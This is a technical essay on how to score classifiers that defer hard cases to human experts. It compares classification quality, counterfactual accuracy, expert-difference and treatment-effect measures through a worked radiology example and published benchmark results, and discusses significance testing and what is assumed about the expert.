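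Condessa and colleagues also present their measures as a way to judge rejectors for a given classifier, so ranking A against B goes beyond that purpose. In the farmland study, however, they recommend classification quality for comparing whole systems, and one of their own comparisons depends on it. They had a model trained on 480 labelled pixels and 50 more labels to use. Using the 50 to train the model further, with no rejection, gave an accuracy of 86.5%. Using them to choose a rejection rate for the original model, which was 84.2% accurate, gave a classification quality of 87.0%, so this looked like the better use of the labels. But if a rejection counts as half an error, the equation above gives that system a loss of 14.4%, compared with 13.5% for the retrained model, which makes further training the better use. If rejections counted for much less, the original conclusion would hold.

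Choe and colleagues say the choice between the two scores should depend on how they will be used. A developer with one model and several possible thresholds can use classification quality, but expected cost is a safer guide if the hospital can estimate the cost of a rejection even roughly. A hospital choosing between vendors should look at ψ if it might need the withheld readings, and so should an auditor. The two scores add up to 2A(r)(1 − r) + r, which is 1.56 for Model A. The hospital can calculate this sum from its log without seeing any withheld reading. For a given log, each withheld reading that turns out to be right therefore raises ψ and lowers classification quality by the same amount.

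Neither score would change if the hospital replaced its radiologist. Model A gets credit for rejecting eight films it would have misread, even if the radiologist's four mistakes were all among those eight.

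## The case for scoring the expert's advantage on rejected cases

Suppose the hospital's radiologist leaves, and the replacement reads only 28 of the 40 rejected films correctly instead of 36. Model A would have read 32 correctly, so the hospital now gets four fewer correct diagnoses by deferring. Model A's counterfactual score and classification quality stay the same. The team score falls from 0.94 to 0.86, but someone who sees only the 0.86 can't tell whether deferring helps or hurts. To find out, they have to compare the radiologist with the model on the rejected films.

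On each of those films, E − S is 1 if only the radiologist is right, −1 if only the model would have been right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

### The effect per deferred case and the total gain

Palomba and colleagues average this difference over the deferred cases and call the result the average treatment effect on the deferred:

τ_ATD = E[E − S | R = 1].

The E inside the brackets is the expert's score. The name τ_ATD comes from medical statistics, where the corresponding figure is the average effect of a drug on the people who took it. In a deferring system, the "treatment" is sending a case to the expert. For Model A, τ_ATD is (36 − 32) / 40 = 0.10 with the original radiologist and −0.10 with the replacement radiologist.

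In one of Palomba and colleagues' examples, an online platform moderates hate speech with a model and passes a small share of the posts to people. After some months, the platform's managers ask what the human moderators have added. High team accuracy doesn't show this, since the model might have got nearly all of the deferred posts right by itself. The researchers compare this to a drug trial, which has to show that patients improved because of the drug.

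Unlike classification quality, a score based on E − S gives no credit for deferring a film that the radiologist misreads too. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, discuss the same problem in deciding whom to treat first. The patients at highest risk often benefit most, but some may be too sick for the treatment to help, just as a film may be too blurred for anyone to read.

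To get the total gain from deferral, subtract the model's score from the system's score on each case. This gives (1 − R) × S + R × E − S, which simplifies to R × (E − S). Averaging over all cases gives

total gain = team score − ψ = rejection rate × τ_ATD.

For Model A, this is 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, or four more correct diagnoses per hundred films.

If we count each deferral as a loss of c correct diagnoses, the net gain is the rejection rate times (τ_ATD − c). The hospital therefore does better with its current deferrals than with none as long as c is below τ_ATD. For Model A, τ_ATD is a tenth of a correct diagnosis per deferred film.

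### The expert-difference score

Choe and colleagues suggest a different score for judging the joint performance of a classifier and an expert. They adapted it from classification quality and gave it a symbol but no name:

θ^E = E[S | R = 0] × P(R = 0) + E[E − S | R = 1] × P(R = 1).

P(R = 0) is the coverage and P(R = 1) is the rejection rate. The score θ^E is the sum of S over the cases the model answers and E − S over the cases it rejects, divided by the total number of cases. Model A gets 58 of its answered films right, and the radiologist gets four more of the rejected films right than A would have, so θ^E is (58 + 4) / 100 = 0.62.

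On a single case, the score is (1 − R) × S + R × E − R × S. The first two terms are the system's score, so

θ^E = team score − E[R × S].

The subtracted term is the share of all cases that the model rejected but would have got right. For Model A this is 0.32, and 0.94 − 0.32 is again 0.62.

This subtraction makes θ^E hard to interpret. A film that the model and the radiologist would both read correctly adds one to the total if the model answers it and nothing if the radiologist does, although the patient gets the right diagnosis either way. This happens because θ^E scores answered cases by the result but rejected cases by the expert's improvement over the model. Scoring all cases by the result would give the team score, and scoring them all by the improvement over the model would give the total gain.

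### Why the weaker model scores higher

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Counterfactual score (ψ) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Expert-difference score (θ^E) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Average effect on the deferred (τ_ATD) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total gain from deferral | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Model B leads on all three scores that use E − S, although its team makes two fewer correct diagnoses. B leads because it would have read only 24 of the 40 rejected films correctly, which leaves the radiologist more mistakes to correct. If B were wrong on all 40, its τ_ATD would rise to 0.90, its total gain to 0.36 and its θ^E to 0.92, while its team score would stay at 0.92.

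In Montreuil and colleagues' study, the image system that deferred every case would do very well on these scores. With five annotators, its τ_ATD, total gain and θ^E were all 0.834, because its classifier was nearly always wrong. The researchers' own system had a good classifier, and its total gain was only 0.068 and its τ_ATD about 0.14.

These figures still accurately measure what the expert added. Suppose two hospitals use models A and B and share one radiologist, who has time to read 40 films. The radiologist would add twelve correct diagnoses at the hospital with Model B and four at the other. The total gain is the right figure for deciding where to send the radiologist. But buying Model B because its total gain is higher would be a mistake, since the hospital would be paying for a model that needs more correcting.

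### The deferral rule that each score favours

Neither Choe and colleagues nor Palomba and colleagues work out which deferral rule would maximise their score, but we can derive it in the same way as for the team score. On a single case, θ^E rearranges to

S + R × (E − 2S).

Deferring therefore raises θ^E only if the expert's expected score is more than twice the model's. No expert can meet this condition if the model is more likely to be right than wrong, because an expected score cannot exceed 1. On the hard films, Model A has an expected score of 0.8, so the radiologist would need more than 1.6. θ^E is therefore highest when Model A reads every film, which gives a score of 0.90. Deferring the 40 films lowers θ^E to 0.62, even though it raises the team score from 0.90 to 0.94.

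That is a serious problem for a measure of joint performance, because a developer who tuned a system to maximise θ^E would turn off most of the useful deferrals.

The total gain doesn't have this problem because, for a given model, it equals the team score minus a constant, so the same deferral rule maximises both. τ_ATD has the problem because it averages over only the deferred cases. Deferring more cases raises this average only if the expert's advantage on the new cases is larger than the current average. τ_ATD is therefore highest when a system defers only the cases where the expert's expected advantage is largest, even if there is just one such case.

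Suppose five of the 40 rejected films come from an old machine. Model A would read two of those five correctly, and the radiologist reads all five correctly. On the other 35, Model A would get 30 right and the radiologist gets 31. The table compares deferring none of the films, only the five, and all 40.

| Model A defers | Team score | Total gain | τ_ATD | θ^E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No films | 0.90 | 0 | undefined | 0.90 |
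| The five from the old machine | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| All 40 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

Deferring only the five films makes τ_ATD six times as high but leaves one more patient with a wrong diagnosis. That may be a good trade if the radiologist is busy, since getting that one extra diagnosis right takes 35 more readings. At a cost of 0.05 per deferral, the system that defers five films scores 0.9275 and the one that defers 40 scores 0.92. But the hospital can't use τ_ATD to choose between them, because it would be higher for the five films even if deferral had no cost. It also hides how little the last 35 deferrals achieve, so a manager who saw that the average effect of 0.10 was above the cost of 0.05 might conclude that all 40 deferrals were worthwhile.

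These objections concern choosing a model or a rule. When both are already fixed, τ_ATD and the total gain can still describe the system well, because they measure how much it gains from its radiologist, per deferred film and per film overall respectively. θ^E is less useful for this, because a value of 0.62 could come from a model that answers 58 films correctly and an expert who adds four, or from a model that answers 30 correctly and an expert who adds 32. Reporting the model's and the expert's contributions separately would be clearer.

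All these scores rank experts in the same order when only the expert changes. If the hospital keeps Model A and its rejection rule, a radiologist who reads 38 of the rejected films correctly beats one who reads 36 correctly on the team score, τ_ATD, the total gain and θ^E.

### Results on data with both answers

Palomba and colleagues measured τ_ATD for seven deferring systems on five datasets with an expert answer for every case. One dataset was synthetic, and the other four consisted of everyday photographs, possibly offensive tweets, chest X-rays and galaxy images. They drew much of their data and code from *Who Should Predict?* (2023), which compares systems by team accuracy at different levels of coverage.

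The "expert" was usually one person picked at random from those who had labelled the case. Thirty people had judged whether each galaxy looked smooth, and the majority view counted as the truth, so an expert accuracy of 74% on the galaxies means that one person agreed with the majority 74% of the time. The researchers trained each system on 70% of the data, used 10% to set thresholds for target coverages from 0% to 90%, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

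People had labelled these cases in advance, so the experiments can't show whether experts answer differently when a system sends them only selected cases. In a study of 226 people, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that the mix of deferred cases can affect participants' accuracy.

The table gives results for the system that Palomba and colleagues picked as the most accurate on each data set. The last three columns show τ_ATD at target coverages of 0%, 50% and 90%.

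| Data | Model alone | Expert alone | Best team accuracy (target coverage) | τ_ATD at 0% | τ_ATD at 50% | τ_ATD at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.689 | 0.772 | 0.900 (40%) | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.402 |
| Photographs | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.978 (70% and 80%) | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.277 |
| Tweets | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.930 (70%) | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.295 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.902 (40%) | 0.039 | 0.140 | 0.179 |
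| Galaxies | 0.843 | 0.743 | 0.856 (80%) | −0.100 | −0.045 | 0.096 |

At a coverage of 0%, the system defers every case, so τ_ATD is the expert's accuracy minus the model's. It mostly rises with coverage, because a system that defers fewer cases defers only those with the highest reject scores. This suggests the systems are fairly good at finding the cases where the expert improves most on the model.

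The galaxy results show why it matters who the expert is. A single person was ten points less accurate than the model overall, so deferring every case lowered accuracy. At each target coverage up to 60%, the team was less accurate than the model alone. The team was more accurate than the model only when it deferred fewer cases, and its accuracy peaked at 0.856 at a target coverage of 80%, where τ_ATD was 0.068.

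Yadlowsky and colleagues separate how well a rule selects cases from how good the treatment is in general. They take the average effect on the top-ranked share of people and subtract the average effect on everyone. The result is zero if the ranking is unrelated to who benefits. For the galaxies at a target coverage of 80%, the result is 0.068 − (−0.100) = 0.168, so the system selected cases well even though the people it deferred to were worse than the model overall. A hospital usually can't do this calculation from its log because the log lacks the expert's scores on the cases the model answered.

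They also consider ways to summarise a whole ranking in a single number. One is to average the difference over every share of people who might be treated, which gives a lot of weight to the first few people in the ranking. Another, which they trace to marketing research, multiplies each difference by the share treated before averaging. Choosing between them is much like choosing between τ_ATD and the total gain, because multiplying by the share treated turns an effect per person into an effect on the whole population.

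Choosing the coverage by τ_ATD can lower the team's accuracy. On the photographs, moving the target coverage from 80% to 90% raised τ_ATD from 0.200 to 0.277, but team accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.965 because the system stopped deferring some images on which people were still better than the model. In an appendix, Palomba and colleagues suggest choosing the coverage with the largest effect, defining "optimal" as the largest increase in accuracy from having experts answer instead of the model. On their photographs, following that advice would lose more than one correct answer in a hundred. The advice makes sense only if the expert's time is expensive, and then the developer should put a cost on that time.

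The reversal between Models A and B also occurs in real data, on the X-rays. At a target coverage of 50%, a system called Asymmetric SoftMax had a τ_ATD of 0.730 and a team accuracy of 0.842, while one called Realizable Surrogate had a τ_ATD of 0.140 and a team accuracy of 0.896. The difference came mainly from the models. When each model read all the X-rays, Asymmetric SoftMax's was right on 51% of them and Realizable Surrogate's on 83%. At target coverages of 80% and 90%, Asymmetric SoftMax's τ_ATD rose to 0.887 while its team accuracy fell to 0.632.

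### Calculating the effect from accuracy

Palomba and colleagues write that the causal effect can't be quantified by examining the deferring system's accuracy, as earlier research did. This is true when the team's accuracy is considered alone, because a team score of 0.94 is compatible with a large effect, no effect or a negative one.

It isn't true if the evaluator also knows the model's accuracy on the same cases and the share deferred. Since the total gain is the rejection rate times τ_ATD,

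τ_ATD = (team score − ψ) / rejection rate.

Palomba and colleagues prove this relationship and explain in their appendix that an evaluator can use it to recover the effect by rescaling. Their accuracy and τ_ATD curves have different shapes because the share of cases deferred changes along the curve, but a reader can calculate one from the other.

This could help the hospital, because the vendor may be unwilling to release the 40 withheld diagnoses but willing to state that Model A would have been right on 90% of these 100 films. The hospital can then calculate (0.94 − 0.90) / 0.4 = 0.10. The vendor's figure must be for the same films, because accuracy could be quite different on another hospital's patients. The hospital should also use the share of films the system actually deferred, which may differ from the target. For the X-rays at a target coverage of 50%, the published accuracies and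 effects imply that both systems deferred about 45% of the films.

The individual answers are still useful because the three totals don't show how certain the result is or whether the effect differs between groups of patients. If we treat the 40 films as a random sample, the standard error of Model A's τ_ATD is about 0.05 if the radiologist corrected four mistakes and introduced none, but about 0.09 if the radiologist corrected eight and introduced four. The result could much more easily be luck in the second case.

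### Effects that are not statistically significant

Palomba and colleagues tested whether each effect differed from zero, which took 665 tests. To avoid false discoveries, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.000075. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real effect.

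For the galaxies, the effect was 0.068 at a target coverage of 80% (p ≈ 0.047) and 0.096 at 90% (p ≈ 0.036). Neither passed the strict cut-off. The researchers noted that accuracy had gone up but the effects were not statistically different from zero, and concluded that deferring would not improve on full automation.

The comparison with accuracy is misleading because the increase in accuracy and τ_ATD are the same result in different units. If τ_ATD is zero, so is the increase. The rise from 0.843 to 0.856 is therefore as uncertain as the effect of 0.068.

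The conclusion also goes too far. In *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026) warn that a statistically non-significant result isn't evidence of no effect, since the study may have been too small to detect one. The galaxy p-values imply ordinary 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.00 to 0.14 and 0.01 to 0.19. These intervals include effects too small to matter and effects large enough to justify hiring an expert.

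There are good reasons not to claim a benefit either. Even if there were no real effects, about 33 of the 665 tests would have p-values below 0.05. The researchers also picked this system because it was the most accurate, which tends to favour systems that were lucky on the test images. Six of the seven systems had positive effects at both coverages, but they were all tested on the same images, so a lucky set of images could have helped several of them at once. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, gives an example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10 and together give one of 0.01, but those studies are separate. The galaxy experiment doesn't establish whether a small amount of deferral helps.

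The same issue affects a more sensitive finding about the chest X-rays. Palomba and colleagues calculated the effect separately for men and women, using Realizable Surrogate. The effects for men passed the cut-off at most coverages, while those for women never did, so the researchers concluded that deferring benefits male patients but not female patients.

At a target coverage of 60%, however, the effect was 0.155 for men and 0.140 for women. The two estimates are almost the same, but only the result for men passed the cut-off. *p value variability and subgroup testing* (Horgan, 2021) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a treatment works equally well in men and women, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect in everyone together. If the participants are split evenly by sex, each half has only about a 50% chance of showing a significant effect, so half the time exactly one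 sex will show one.

Finding out whether the effects differ requires testing the difference between them, as Godolphin and colleagues and Horgan both recommend. We can do this roughly from the published effects and p-values. At a target coverage of 60%, the difference between men and women is 0.015 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is no evidence of a difference. At 90%, the effects are 0.261 for men and 0.079 for women. That difference of 0.182 has a standard error of about 0.08 and a p-value of about 0.02, without adjusting for having looked at ten coverages.

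Men may therefore have gained more than women when this system deferred very few films. But with One Vs All, another of the seven systems, women gained more than men at target coverages of 80% and 90%, so any gap may come from which films a particular system defers. With Realizable Surrogate, the estimated effect for women was positive at every coverage, so it's hard to say that they didn't benefit.

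## What changes when the expert is perfect, fixed or random

Depending on what the hospital cares about, the radiologist who read 36 of the 40 rejected films correctly could represent only that person, whoever is on duty, or three radiologists voting. The formulas stay the same, but E means something different in each case, so every score that uses E has a different estimand.

| Who counts as the expert | E on one film | What the hospital learns |
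|---|---|---|
| An oracle | Always 1 | How deferral would do with a perfect reader |
| One named radiologist | 1 if that person's recorded reading was right | How deferral does with that person |
| A random member of a pool | 1 or 0, depending on who reads the film | How deferral does on average with whoever is on duty |
| A panel's majority | 1 if most of the panel was right | How deferral does if several people read each film |

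### An expert who is always right

Classification quality (θ), which gives a model credit for rejecting its own mistakes, is the expert-difference score with an oracle as the expert. To see this, split the difference on a rejected case into two parts:

E − S = (1 − S) + (E − 1).

The part 1 − S is the credit that θ gives for rejecting a mistake. The part E − 1 is 0 if the expert is right and −1 if the expert is wrong. Averaging over the rejected cases and adding the answered ones gives an identity that Choe and colleagues state in an appendix:

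θ^E = θ + E[E − 1 | R = 1] × P(R = 1).

An imperfect expert lowers the score by the rejection rate times the expert's error rate on rejected cases. Model A rejects 40% of cases and scores 0.66 with an oracle. Its score falls by 0.4 × 0.1 to 0.62 with a radiologist who is right 90% of the time, and by 0.4 × 0.5 to 0.46 with one who is right half the time. The team score falls by the same amounts, from 0.98 to 0.94 and 0.78 respectively.

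Assuming an oracle doesn't distort a comparison if both systems' scores would fall by the same amount with the real expert. Models A and B reject the same 40 films, so each loses 0.04 with the original radiologist. But suppose two other systems, C and D, reject different films from each other, and C rejects blurred ones, which the radiologist often misreads too.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
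| Rejection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Classification quality (θ) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Radiologist's error rate on rejected films | 40% | 5% |
| Amount lost | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Expert-difference score (θ^E) | 0.56 | 0.64 |

System C looks better with an oracle and worse with the actual radiologist. The ranking can also change when the radiologist is equally accurate on both sets of films but the systems reject different amounts. If the radiologist errs on 10% of films, a system that rejects 60% of films falls from 0.70 to 0.64, while one that rejects 20% falls from 0.68 to 0.66.

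Researchers also use the word "oracle" more loosely. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) object that most methods treat the expert as a "fixed oracle", meaning one whose reliability never changes. Montreuil and colleagues use "expert oracle" for an ideal choice among several fallible experts. On their forest data, this ideal choice was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the best single expert.

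If an ideal choice means picking someone who turns out to be right, it may be impossible in practice. When five people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one is right 97% of the time, but nobody can tell in advance which one. The best rule in *When More Experts Hurt* instead picks the expert with the highest chance of being right on the case, which is one half for coin-tossers.

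### A named person or a random member of a pool

Many published tests draw the expert's answer at random from a pool of people. If a share p of the hospital's radiologists would read a certain film correctly, the average of E on that film over the pool is p. An evaluator who only wants an average over the pool can replace E with p, because the team score, the total gain, τ_ATD and θ^E all add up E without squaring it or multiplying it by another expert's score.

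CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs that several of these studies use, has enough labels to do this. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recruited 2,571 people online to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Each person labelled 200 images, 20 from each category. After removing 14 people who did badly on obvious images, the researchers had 511,400 labels, or about 51 per image.

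Mozannar and Sontag simulated an annotator by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. Over 100 runs, the annotator's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points, not much smaller than the 0.26-point gap between two versions of their system. An evaluator could remove this variation by using the share of the 51 people who were right about each image instead of drawing one label.

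Drawing a new person for every image also produces an expert who behaves like nobody in the pool. Suppose half the radiologists read 95% of hard films correctly and the other half read 65%. A simulation that draws a new radiologist for each of 1,000 hard films will give an accuracy of about 80%, the same as Model A's, so deferral will appear to gain nothing. But a hospital that employs one of these radiologists will gain or lose about 15 correct diagnoses per hundred deferred films, depending on which one it employs.

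Researchers often model an expert's answer as a random draw from human labels. Okati and colleagues draw a human answer separately for each deferred case. *New Image Statistics for Detecting Disturbed Galaxy Morphologies at High Redshift* (2013) assumes that a new expert will call a galaxy a merger with a probability equal to the share of 42 annotators who did. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) divides the CIFAR-10H labels into three groups and treats each group as an expert who answers by drawing one of its labels. With added noise, the three experts were right 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2% of the time. Three real people would probably differ more, because each of these experts is an average over many people.

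It is hard to test a real individual with CIFAR-10H because each person labelled only 2% of the images. In Montreuil and colleagues' experiment, the researchers must therefore have filled in about 98% of the annotators' answers. They say they did this using how common each category was. But the ten categories are equally common, so answers that ignored the image would be right only about a tenth of the time, and the system that deferred everything was 95% accurate. The filled-in answers presumably used each image's true category. If so, these experts may reflect how well people recognise cats or horses in general, but not which pictures a particular person found difficult.

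Mou and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by replaying 200 real answers from each of three annotators in their original order. Their system, which adjusts as the expert's accuracy changes during a session, beat an ordinary deferral system by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for the three annotators. The 95% confidence intervals for the two larger gains were 1.7 to 6.0 and 0.5 to 3.3, but 200 answers were too few to establish the smallest gain.

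The main test was a simulation with 20,000 generated sequences per trained model. It gave similar gains of 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points, with much less noise than the replay. The simulated expert was equally likely to err on any image at a given point in the session, so the replay is a useful check on the simulation.

### Patients helped and patients harmed

Two experts can have the same average effect but affect individual patients differently. Palomba and colleagues call E − S on one deferred case the individual causal effect, and anyone with both answers can calculate it. If the expert is a random member of a pool, however, E − S describes only the effect of deferring to the person who read that case. Suppose Model A would read a film correctly, and so would nine of the ten radiologists in the pool. The effect of deferring the film is 0 if one of those nine is on duty and −1 if the tenth is.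 The average effect over the pool is −0.1, which no single reading can produce.

Deferral helps a patient if only the radiologist is right and harms a patient if only the model is right. The average effect is the share of patients helped minus the share harmed, a relationship that *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) gives for medical treatments. The average accuracy of the radiologist and of the model are enough to calculate this difference, but they give only a range for each share, as *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) explains.

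On the rejected films, the radiologist's accuracy is 0.9 and Model A's is 0.8. The model may have misread all, some or none of the films the radiologist misreads, so deferral harms between 0% and 10% of the patients. The share it helps is 10 percentage points higher, between 10% and 20%. If the radiologist and the model make errors independently, deferral harms 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the patients and helps 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

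Dividing the films into groups can narrow the range. Suppose 20 of the 40 rejected films come from the emergency department and 20 from the wards.

| | Emergency | Wards | All rejected films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 36 of 40 |
| Model A right | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 32 of 40 |
| Patients harmed by deferral | 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The totals for all 40 films are the same as before, and on their own they are consistent with deferral harming no one. But on the ward films, the model would have been right on two more films than the radiologist was, so deferral must have harmed at least two patients. The hospital might respond by letting the model read the ward films. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) studies how to choose groups that give the narrowest range for the harm rate, and credits Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with the original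 bounds for ungrouped data. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the share of people a treatment harms.

An evaluator who has both the model's and a particular radiologist's answers for every rejected film doesn't need these bounds, because they can count the films that the model gets right and the radiologist misreads. For a pool of radiologists, the chance of harm on each film the model gets right is the share of radiologists who would misread it. Estimating that share requires several readings per film, just as CIFAR-10H has several labels per image.

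### One radiologist or a panel of three

The hospital could also send each deferred film to three radiologists and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and they make errors independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

Model A is also right on 80% of hard films, so deferring to one of these radiologists doesn't improve accuracy on average. Deferring to the panel adds an average of 9.6 correct diagnoses per hundred films, but requires three readings per film. If we subtract c correct diagnoses for each reading, the net gain per film is 0.096 − 3c, which is positive only when c is below 0.032.

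The assumption of independent errors is doubtful because some films mislead most people. Suppose every radiologist reads the same three quarters of the deferred films correctly but has a 20% chance of being right on each of the rest. Each radiologist's overall accuracy is still 80%. But a majority of three is right on about 10% of the misleading films, so the panel's overall accuracy is 77.6%, lower than one radiologist's.

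This is more of a concern with deferral, which tends to select hard cases. A panel that does well on ordinary films may do much worse on the deferred ones. An evaluator who wants to know what a panel would add should therefore measure the majority's accuracy on deferred films directly. It can't be calculated from the accuracy of individual radiologists without knowing how their errors overlap.

### Resampling the experts as well as the cases

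The uncertainty in a score also depends on which expert the score is meant to describe. For one named radiologist, the uncertainty comes from the choice of films. The evaluator can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of films from the test set with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores gives a 95% confidence interval.

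Mou and colleagues used a version of this method for their replayed answers. They redrew blocks of answers instead of single ones, which preserves short runs of good or bad performance, and compared both systems on the same blocks. The resulting intervals describe how the results might vary if the same annotator labelled more images, but they don't account for differences between annotators.

For a pool of radiologists, the evaluator has to redraw the people as well as the films. If ten radiologists took part, the evaluator draws ten names with replacement in each repetition, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The score is then calculated from the chosen radiologists' readings of the chosen films. If all the radiologists read the same films, the evaluator should use one redrawn set for everyone, because a difficult film can cause several radiologists to make a mistake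 at once.

Suppose radiologists' accuracy on hard films averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between radiologists. If one radiologist reads 400 films, their score estimates their own accuracy with a standard error of about 0.015, but the pool's average with a standard error of about 0.052. Having them read more films can't bring the error for the pool's average below 0.05. If ten radiologists each read 40 different films, there are still 400 readings, but that error drops to about 0.022.

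Montreuil and colleagues tested their system on CIFAR-10H with five random sets of five annotators, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.005 across the sets. The classifier's accuracy when used alone barely changed between sets, which suggests that the 2,000 test images stayed the same.

At an accuracy of 0.96, the choice of 2,000 images adds a standard error of about 0.004, which the reported spread doesn't include. The next-best system scored 0.959. Testing both systems with the same images and annotators cancels some of the noise, but a gap of 0.001 is still too small to show which system is better.

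### When the expert's answer becomes the truth

Choe and colleagues say that the expert's average score on rejected cases is observable, even if the expert's answers are random. This is correct as long as the evaluator has the true answers from a separate source. The hospital's log contains the radiologist's readings, but the hospital needs something like a biopsy result to score them, and sometimes the only diagnosis on record is the radiologist's own.

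An evaluator who treats that reading as the truth makes the radiologist an oracle by definition, with E = 1 on every film. The model's score becomes its rate of agreement with the radiologist. Suppose the question is yes or no, the radiologist's accuracy is 0.9, the model's is 0.8, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.72) or both are wrong (0.02). The model's accuracy therefore appears to be 0.74, and deferral appears to gain 0.26 when it really gains 0.10.

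When the model and the expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Using the expert's answers as the truth counts every patient harmed as a patient helped, so the apparent gain is the share helped plus the share harmed, 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The real gain is the share helped minus the share harmed, 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10.

The apparent gain can also rise when the expert gets worse. The replacement radiologist is right on 70% of the rejected films, and the real gain is −0.10. If this radiologist's errors are also independent of the model's, the two disagree on 38% of films, and the apparent gain is 0.38.

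The galaxy data in Palomba and colleagues' study have a milder version of this problem, because the expert was one of the 30 annotators whose majority view counted as the truth. If everyone were guessing about a galaxy, each of the 30 would still agree with the majority about 57% of the time, while an outsider would agree 50% of the time. The bias almost disappears if nearly everyone recognises the galaxy. It would be much larger with a panel of three, whose members would agree with the majority 75% of the time by guessing. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the other 29 would remove the bias.

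A bigger question is whether the majority is right. The images come from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies by shape. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) explains that small, faint or distant spiral galaxies can look elliptical because their arms are hard to see. Many volunteers may therefore make the same mistake. The project's first release gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority, but this can't correct an error that most volunteers share.

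Labels for later data can come from raw votes, which describe what people saw in the image, or from corrected votes. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) explains that the corrected votes estimate how people would have classified each galaxy at a standard distance, which brings them closer to the galaxy's true shape. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018) uses labels based on raw votes as "ground truth" and acknowledges that this is subjective.

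This affects how to read Palomba and colleagues' finding that a single annotator was ten points less accurate than the model. They trained and tested the model on predicting the majority's answer, while the annotators only reported what they saw. The model predicted the majority better than one annotator did, which matters if the system is meant to reproduce the crowd's labels. But the result doesn't show that the model was better at recognising a galaxy's true shape.

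CIFAR-10H is better in this respect because the correct categories come from the original CIFAR-10 collection, not from the people who later labelled the images. The original categories may still contain mistakes. Peterson and colleagues point out that the categories in such collections are also human decisions, made by consensus or by the collections' creators.

### Experts who give only a label

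A score that rewards well-judged probabilities can favour the model if the expert gives only a label. For example, the Brier score, in the form that Choe and colleagues use, is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities given to each category. With two possible diagnoses, a radiologist who names one is treated as 100% certain, and so scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A radiologist who is right on 82% of films averages 0.64.

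Suppose a model is right on 80% of the same films and always states a confidence of 80%. It scores 0.92 when right and −0.28 when wrong, for an average of 0.68. The radiologist is right more often than the model, but the average of E − S is −0.04, which would count against deferring.

The hospital can ask its radiologists to state probabilities too. If that isn't practical, it can use a radiologist's record on earlier films to turn each label into a probability. Treating this radiologist's answers as 82% certain raises the average score to about 0.70, which is higher than the model's.

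In their chest X-ray tests, Mou and colleagues scored each possible finding, such as a fracture, using the simulated expert's yes or no if the system deferred and the model's probability if it didn't. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a film with the finding gets a higher score than a film without it. A film that gets a "yes" from the expert therefore ranks above one to which the model gives a 99% probability, even if the expert is usually less reliable than that.

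In one of the two settings, adapting to changes in the expert raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.837. Some of a difference like this can come from how the expert's labels and the model's probabilities are ranked together, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of extra correct diagnoses. An evaluator also can't use the oracle identity to work out how much the expert's mistakes lower the AUROC, because the AUROC compares pairs of films instead of averaging a score over films.

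## Estimating the model's missing answers when rejection is partly random

The easiest way to find out how a model would have done on the cases it rejected is to save its answers. With the separated rejector that Hendrickx and colleagues describe, the model produces no answers for rejected films, so someone has to run it on them afterwards. Either way, the evaluator knows S on every film and can calculate every score by subtraction.

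A hospital that bought its software may be unable to get the predictions the model withheld. Palomba and colleagues mention that running the model is costly and can disclose sensitive data. They also suggest that the law might not oblige an owner to give an auditor the withheld predictions, since these were never the system's actual output. An auditor who arrives a year later may find that nobody kept the predictions and that the vendor has updated the model.

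Choe and colleagues show how to estimate the missing scores from the answers the model did give. Their method works if the system sometimes answers the kinds of cases it usually rejects.

### When answered cases can stand in for rejected ones

The method requires two conditions. One is that scores are missing at random, which means that among cases with the same input x, rejection is unrelated to the score S. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the test data are independent of the data used to train the system. For a given film, the model's prediction is fixed, so whether it is right depends only on the true diagnosis. The system doesn't have access to that diagnosis, so it decides whether to reject the film using only the film itself and perhaps a random draw.

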